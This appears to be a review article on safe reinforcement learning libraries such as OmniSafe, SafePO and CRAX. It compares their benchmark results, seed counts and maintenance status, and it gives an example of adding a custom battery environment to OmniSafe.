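PPOLag stays within the cost limit on the most tasks, but TRPOLag exceeds it by less on average. The mean excess over the eight tasks is 4.6 for TRPOLag, 9.9 for PPOLag and 15.1 for CPO. Several of TRPOLag's failures are tiny, with costs of 25.10, 26.00 and 26.80, while PPOLag's worst cost is 55.5. TRPOLag also earns more reward than PPOLag on six of the eight tasks, so it is the better baseline for them.

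The early-termination variants meet the limit on every navigation task. On several, their cost is exactly 25.00 ± 0.00, which means that every evaluation episode stopped after using up its cost budget. This doesn't show that the agent could have continued safely for the rest of the 1,000 steps, so ranking these variants above PPOLag on cost alone would be misleading.

PPOSaute meets the cost limit on six of the eight tasks, but its reward is negative on all four Button tasks, so a low cost there is little evidence that it can press buttons safely.

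### One task in two libraries

The two Peking University libraries can be compared directly on PointGoal1:

| Algorithm | SafePO reward | SafePO cost | OmniSafe reward | OmniSafe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.32 | 48.20 | 25.44 ± 5.43 | 55.72 ± 35.55 |
| PPO-Lag | 12.46 | 37.62 | 12.96 ± 6.95 | 25.80 ± 34.99 |
| TRPO-Lag | 18.99 | 22.87 | 18.51 ± 3.83 | 22.98 ± 8.45 |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 | 20.46 ± 1.38 | 28.84 ± 7.76 |

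The results for CPO and TRPO-Lag agree closely. PPO-Lag's rewards are also close, but its cost is almost 12 higher in SafePO. If 34.99 is the standard deviation over ten evaluations, the standard error of the mean is about 11, so chance could explain the gap. SafePO's table doesn't include a spread.

The agreement between OmniSafe's and SafePO's scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine of the ten people who wrote the OmniSafe paper also wrote the Safety-Gymnasium paper, which introduced SafePO. Shared habits, settings or mistakes could produce matching scores. The comparison can catch a mistake that affects only one library, but it is not an independent replication.

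### What outside researchers found

Spoor and colleagues ran the most extensive outside test of OmniSafe's Lagrangian methods. They trained 2,480 agents on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten seeds for each configuration. In part of the study, they held λ fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10 to map the reward available at each level of cost. In the rest, they compared the best fixed value with PPOLag's gradient ascent and with CPPOPID, at two cost limits per task.

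On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, PPOLag reached a reward of 22.83 at a cost of 25.52. OmniSafe's own table reports a reward of only 12.96 at nearly the same cost. The runs with the higher reward were 3.5 times as long as OmniSafe's, and they also differed in using two hidden layers of 512 units, starting λ at 1, and rescaling the reward and cost gradients to balance them. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these changes, but it shows that PPOLag can score well above OmniSafe's published result. A new algorithm that beats 12.96 may therefore only be beating a poorly tuned baseline.

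Neither way of updating λ was consistently better, and the results depended heavily on the cost limit. When Spoor and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 10 on PointGoal1, PPOLag's reward fell to 6.62 and its cost to 9.06. CPPOPID's reward was still 22.34, but its cost was 27.47, nearly three times the limit. They tried only one set of PID gains, with no derivative term, so these results don't show how PID control performs in general. They recommend testing at several limits, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, because a single limit can happen to favour one method.

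In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe RL methods, which they rewrote in JAX, a framework that can run both the simulation and the training on a GPU. This was fast enough for them to train for 500 million steps and study how many seeds a comparison needs. They trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks and measured the 95% confidence interval of the final score. The interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and more seeds narrowed it only a little further.

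By that standard, OmniSafe's five seeds are a reasonable minimum. Three seeds, the number used for FSRL's *Benchmarks* and by Ray and colleagues, are too few to separate methods with similar scores. A narrow interval from three seeds can also be misleading. On two CRAX tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, which made the interval narrower than it was with 20 runs.

Tomilin and colleagues also varied each method's settings. For PPO-Lag, its PID version and FOCOPS, cost stayed close to the limit under most settings, while reward depended heavily on ordinary RL settings. On Point Push, lowering PPO's clipping range, which is unrelated to safety, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS.

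This need not conflict with Spoor and colleagues' finding that results are highly sensitive to λ, because the two studies varied different things. A fixed λ directly sets the trade-off between reward and cost, so changing it changes the result. An adaptive λ can correct for a poor starting value or learning rate, given enough training. Training for 500 million steps gives it much more time to do so than OmniSafe's 10 million.

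The CRAX results also show that a ranking from one library can be a poor guide to the ranking in another. In CRAX, P3O, a penalty method, achieved the highest reward among safe policies more often than any other method. In OmniSafe's table it is one of the weakest methods on navigation, with a reward of 1.6 and a cost of 31.1 on PointGoal1. CRAX uses different tasks and trains for much longer, so both results could be right. PPO-Lag was safe in 96% of CRAX's combinations of task and difficulty, but rarely had the best reward. CRAX doesn't include CPO, so it doesn't test the 2019 ranking further.

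### Harm during training

Final cost doesn't measure the harm an agent did while learning. Suppose two agents each train for 10,000 episodes and finish at a cost of 25 per episode. One stays at 25 throughout and spends 250,000 steps in hazards. The other has a cost of 60 for its first 2,000 episodes and 25 after that, so it spends 320,000 steps in hazards. SafePO's or OmniSafe's results table would show the same cost for both agents.

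Training usually takes place in simulation, where nobody gets hurt. Ji and colleagues accept this as current practice but expect more training to take place in the real world, because things like human behaviour are hard to simulate. The cost rate that Ray and colleagues reported in 2019 remains useful for real-world training. For an OmniSafe run, it is the average episode cost over all 500 epochs divided by 1,000.

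The cost rate is still an average, so it can be low even when some episodes have very high costs. *Saute RL* (Sootla et al., 2022) reported upper quantiles of cost as well as the mean. In its training results on a car navigation task, PID control had a lower mean cost than TRPO-Lag (13.72 against 16.65) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). The paper found no significant difference between the two methods, even after considerable tuning.

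SafePO's developers were more positive about PID control, which they found kept costs steadier throughout training than the ordinary multiplier did. They also found that CPO's cost varied less than PPO-Lag's but exceeded the limit more often, so a steady cost does not necessarily mean a policy is safe. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends the PID approach with a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. It reported less oscillation than the classical and PID methods, but only in simulation.

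All these multipliers are adjusted after harm has already happened. A safety filter, like GUARD's Safety Layer, corrects unsafe actions before the agent takes them, and can do so throughout training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that, in the long run, an agent trained with a suitable filter performs as well as one trained directly under hard safety constraints, and supports the theory with experiments in Safety-Gymnasium. Of the approaches here, filtering addresses the objection most directly, but it requires a filter that can recognise unsafe actions before the agent has learned anything. That is much easier when hazards are circles at known positions than when a robot has to work around people.

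## Who uses the libraries, and how well they are maintained

The documented users of these libraries are mostly researchers testing new algorithms. OmniSafe's README, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, lists six papers from 2023 and 2024 that use the library, including *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It gives each paper's title and venue but not what the researchers used from the library. FSRL's README, also on Ecosyste.ms, has no such list. More recent papers describe their use in more detail, and all the cases below involve OmniSafe.

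### Borrowing baselines

Some researchers run OmniSafe's algorithms as baselines and write their own method outside the library. *ProSh* (2025) adds a shield, a kind of safety filter, to the off-policy algorithm TD3. It compares this method with OmniSafe's TD3-Lag, PID-Lagrangian, CPO, FOCOPS and PPOSaute on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using three seeds and OmniSafe's settings for each task.

ProSh uses TD3 code from Stable-Baselines3, so some of the difference between its results and those of TD3-Lag could come from the two versions of TD3. A library's supplied settings can also make a baseline look weak, as Spoor and colleagues showed when they reran PPOLag.

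*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares OmniSafe's PPO-Lag and CPO with a shielded PPO on small problems, including a version of Pacman. The paper's shortest runs last 25,000 steps. OmniSafe's benchmark uses batches of 20,000 steps, and at that size PPO-Lag would adjust its multiplier only once in such a run. Short experiments with the library therefore need smaller batches than the benchmark uses.

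The source of a baseline's code is not always clear. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, supports 14 safe RL algorithms. All 14 are in OmniSafe's registry, and one is called OnCRPO, OmniSafe's name for an algorithm that the paper introducing it calls CRPO. These matches suggest shared code but don't prove it.

### Working inside OmniSafe

*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran all its experiments in OmniSafe. It compared a new off-policy method with the library's DDPG and SAC, each with a classical and a PID multiplier. Using one framework reduces the risk that differences in the surrounding code affect the comparison.

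However, the paper left out CPO, PPO-Lag and CUP on the grounds that on-policy algorithms have high variance and converge slowly. This reason is weak because an OmniSafe user can run PPOLag by changing one name. Tomilin and colleagues also compared SAC-Lag with PPO-Lag on four tasks and found neither consistently better.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also ran its experiments in OmniSafe, on eight tasks from Safe MuJoCo, Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety Gym. For moving robots, it defined cost as speed, so cost grows continuously instead of jumping from 0 to 1. OmniSafe's README lists only Safety-Gymnasium tasks as supported, so the Bullet tasks probably needed custom code to connect them to OmniSafe.

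### Power grids and factories

The best-documented practical application is in industrial planning. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents nine simulated environments built at Purdue University with a co-author from ExxonMobil. The tasks include scheduling generators, charging batteries on a power grid, managing a supply chain and planning compressor maintenance.

A wrapper of fewer than 50 lines connects SafeOR-Gym's environments to OmniSafe. The larger change is that SafeOR-Gym returns a separate cost when an agent breaks a constraint, whereas earlier suites of this kind only subtract a penalty from the reward. For example, if the agent orders a batch larger than the available materials allow, the simulator shrinks the batch and returns a cost for the difference. A policy trained this way may rely on those corrections, so a real plant would need them too.

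Ramanujam and colleagues tested eight OmniSafe algorithms on eight case studies with a cost limit of 25. Most of the problems have no randomness, so a conventional optimisation solver could find the best possible reward. In five of the eight cases, at least one algorithm came within 35% of that optimum while staying within the cost limit. No algorithm did so in the other three, which were blending materials and two production-scheduling problems.

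TRPOLag did best overall and met the limit in five cases. DDPGLag and SACPID each met it in one. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute these results to the structure of the problems. They say a tiny change in an action can start a different sequence of tasks, so reward and cost jump, and updates to the policy and the multiplier become unstable. On several problems, the costs for P3O and FOCOPS also differed widely between training and evaluation.

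The solver is the better tool for problems this small and predictable. Safe RL would be more useful where demand or equipment failures are uncertain, but only one of the eight cases included such uncertainty.

None of the work described here reports a policy trained with OmniSafe, SafePO or FSRL controlling a real power system, vehicle or robot. ExxonMobil was involved in SafeOR-Gym, but the experiments used simulated plants, so its involvement is not evidence of deployment. Companies may use the libraries without publishing anything.

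### Connecting an environment to OmniSafe

OmniSafe's *Environments Customization* describes two ways to add a custom environment. Users who installed the library from PyPI, Python's public package index, can keep their environment file in any folder and import OmniSafe into it. Those who work from the source code put the file in `omnisafe/envs/` and import it in that folder's `__init__.py`.

For example, a battery earns reward by selling power and should keep its charge above 20%. An episode lasts 24 steps, one per hour.

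1. **Register it.** The class inherits from `CMDP`, has `@env_register` above it and lists its name, `Battery-v0`, in `_support_envs`. It also defines the observation space (the charge) and the action space (how fast to charge or discharge).
2. **Return a cost at every step.** The `step()` function returns six values: observation, reward, cost, whether the episode has ended, whether time ran out, and extra information.
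3. **Choose the wrappers.** OmniSafe recommends setting `need_auto_reset_wrapper` and `need_time_limit_wrapper` to `True`. The first restarts finished episodes, and the second ends an episode after `max_episode_steps`, here 24. Anyone who turns them off has to write that logic into `step()`.
4. **Set the cost limit.** This belongs to the algorithm's configuration, not the environment.

The battery's `step()` function could look like this:

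```python
def step(self, action):
    old = self._charge
    self._charge = (old + 0.2 * action).clamp(0.0, 1.0)
    reward = (old - self._charge).sum()         # energy sold
    cost = (self._charge < 0.2).float().sum()   # 1 if charge is too low
    done = torch.as_tensor(False)               # the wrapper ends the episode
    obs = self._charge.clone()
    return obs, reward, cost, done, done, {'final_observation': obs}
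```

The training script then sets the limit:

```python
agent = omnisafe.Agent('PPOLag', 'Battery-v0', custom_cfgs={
    'lagrange_cfgs': {'cost_limit': 1.0},
})
agent.learn()
```

For CPO, `cost_limit` goes under `algo_cfgs` instead. The usual limit of 25 would have no effect here, because a 24-step episode can't cost more than 24. The multiplier would drop to zero and PPOLag would behave like ordinary PPO. A limit of 1 allows an average of one hour a day below 20%.

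Some published benchmarks also have limits that have no effect. Tomilin and colleagues found that unconstrained PPO finished within the limit of 25 on two of the easiest-level tasks in CRAX. Training unconstrained PPO first is a simple way to check whether a proposed limit has any effect. *OmniPiano* sets its limits at 2% or 5% of the nominal length of the piece instead of using a fixed number.

The remaining methods can follow the template in OmniSafe (2024). The template's rewards and costs are random numbers up to 10,000, so it only tests the connection. Its `set_seed()` seeds only Python's `random` module. An environment that draws random numbers from NumPy or PyTorch has to seed those too, or two runs with the same seed may differ.

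### Releases, bugs and Python versions

OmniSafe has changed little since 2024. Safety CLI, which tracks Python packages, lists OmniSafe's latest full release as version 0.5.0, dated 4 May 2024, along with a pre-release numbered 0.5.1b0. An archived GitHub page of PKU-Alignment, the Peking University team behind the library, shows OmniSafe with 11 open issues and an update on 15 October 2024. In May 2026, SourcePulse's *omnisafe by PKU-Alignment* listed the last commit as a year old and showed one new issue and one pull request (a proposed code change) in the previous 30 days.

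SafePO has been inactive for longer. In March 2026, Ecosyste.ms still listed its last push as 20 March 2024. Neither SafePO nor OmniSafe was then among the ten most recently updated repositories on PKU-Alignment's page, the least recent of which was updated on 30 March 2025.

Outdated supporting software is a bigger problem than old algorithm code. An old implementation of CPO can still be correct, since the algorithm hasn't changed, but OmniSafe's installation instructions still specify a Python 3.8 environment. Python's developers have ended support for every version that OmniSafe's team tests, most recently 3.10 in October 2026.

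Safety-Gymnasium is more active, with an update on 4 December 2025, but it had 12 open issues in March 2026. A count from autumn 2025 found that users had opened nine issues in the previous year and the maintainers had closed none of them. Ji and colleagues say the library doesn't support Python 3.11 because of a conflict with the package pygame. It also requires exact versions of six other packages, including MuJoCo 2.3.0, so it is best installed in its own environment. Versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0, which updated the camera-based and robot-hand tasks, were too large for PyPI and have to be downloaded from GitHub.

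FSRL had reached only version 0.1.0 on PyPI by late 2024. It requires Python 3.8 or later, and its developers warned users to expect major updates.

OmniSafe's developers have also withdrawn a release, version 0.2.0. Their notice on PyPI says that "some inevitable bugs" appeared in it, but they did not identify the bugs. The same page advertised more than 40 "experimentally validated algorithms", so that description did not guarantee that the code worked.

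A changelog on Safety CLI lists other early fixes, including some to off-policy logging and to the performance of Simmer and the PID methods. It also lists new default settings for the first-order algorithms, so a paper that used "OmniSafe's default settings" needs to give the version number for others to repeat its experiments.

### What the popularity figures mean

The number of GitHub stars has kept growing even though the code has hardly changed:

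| Repository | Earlier count | March 2026 | July 2026 | Forks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe | 969 (January 2025) | about 1,100 | about 1,100 | 159 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 478 (autumn 2025) | 538 | 571 | 81 |
| SafePO | 356 (May 2025) | 395 | 415 | 61 |

The July figures come from PKU-Alignment. People star a project to bookmark or endorse it, and they fork it to copy the repository, perhaps to modify it. Neither action shows that they finished an experiment or deployed a system.

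Download counts aren't a reliable measure of use either. PyPI recorded 718 downloads of Safety-Gymnasium in one month of 2025. That figure can include automated tests and repeated installations by the same person, and it excludes anyone who downloaded the newer versions from GitHub.

### Why some researchers use something else

Speed is the best-documented reason. Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX because most safe RL research still simulates its environments on CPUs. On three tasks shared by both benchmarks, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, while CRAX reached 340,000 to about a million on the same machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The researchers completed all their experiments in two weeks and estimated that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed close to a year.

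But Safety-Gymnasium was faster than CRAX with only a few parallel environments. CRAX also lacks multi-agent and model-based algorithms, and its simulator doesn't yet support every type of collision that ordinary MuJoCo does. A researcher who needs only a few runs on existing tasks has little reason to switch to CRAX.

Switching also makes old scores hard to use, because CRAX deliberately makes most of the tasks it inherits harder. Tomilin and colleagues checked Ant Velocity, a task that closely matches the original, by training their PPO-Lag and OmniSafe's for 2 million steps with ten seeds each. Both ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost around 25. CRAX reached that reward after about 1 million steps and OmniSafe after 1.9 million, but the two differ in network size, physics and how they handle actions. The test supports CRAX's version of that task but provides little evidence about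 the others.

The Peking University team has partly addressed the speed problem. OmniSafe can spread training over several processes, and Safety-Gymnasium's robot-hand tasks run on a GPU, but neither library runs the widely used navigation tasks on a GPU.

Distrust of existing code is another reason. FSRL's developers argue in their README that OpenAI's version of CPO fails to meet its constraints and that papers relying on it may have repeated the failure. They report that their own version is safe on most tasks with suitable settings.

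Some researchers also need safety rules that depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot may be allowed to enter a kitchen, but not after driving through a spill. *RECREG* (2026) handles such rules by tracking the relevant history alongside the robot's state. A backup policy takes over when the predicted risk of an action exceeds that step's allowance. If the allowances add up to at most 1%, and the backup policy is safe enough from the start, the chance of ever breaking the rule is at most 1%. A CMDP with a limit on average cost does not guarantee such a bound.

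MASA's *Create a New Environment* describes a toolkit that makes events like these easier to express. The user writes one function that labels what is happening, such as "spill", and another that turns labels into costs. In OmniSafe, the user would have to build both into `step()`.

### Safe RLHF

PKU-Alignment's other projects include Safe RLHF, which applies constrained RL to language models. Its subtitle, *Constrained Value Alignment via Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suggests that it shares an approach with OmniSafe and SafePO, but it is unclear whether it reuses their code. Neither the team's GitHub page nor OmniSafe's README mentions any reuse, and the README doesn't list Safe RLHF among the papers that use the library.

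PKU-Alignment seems to have shifted its attention to language models. It describes them as its focus, and it updated Safe RLHF in November 2025, well after the last recorded changes to OmniSafe and SafePO.
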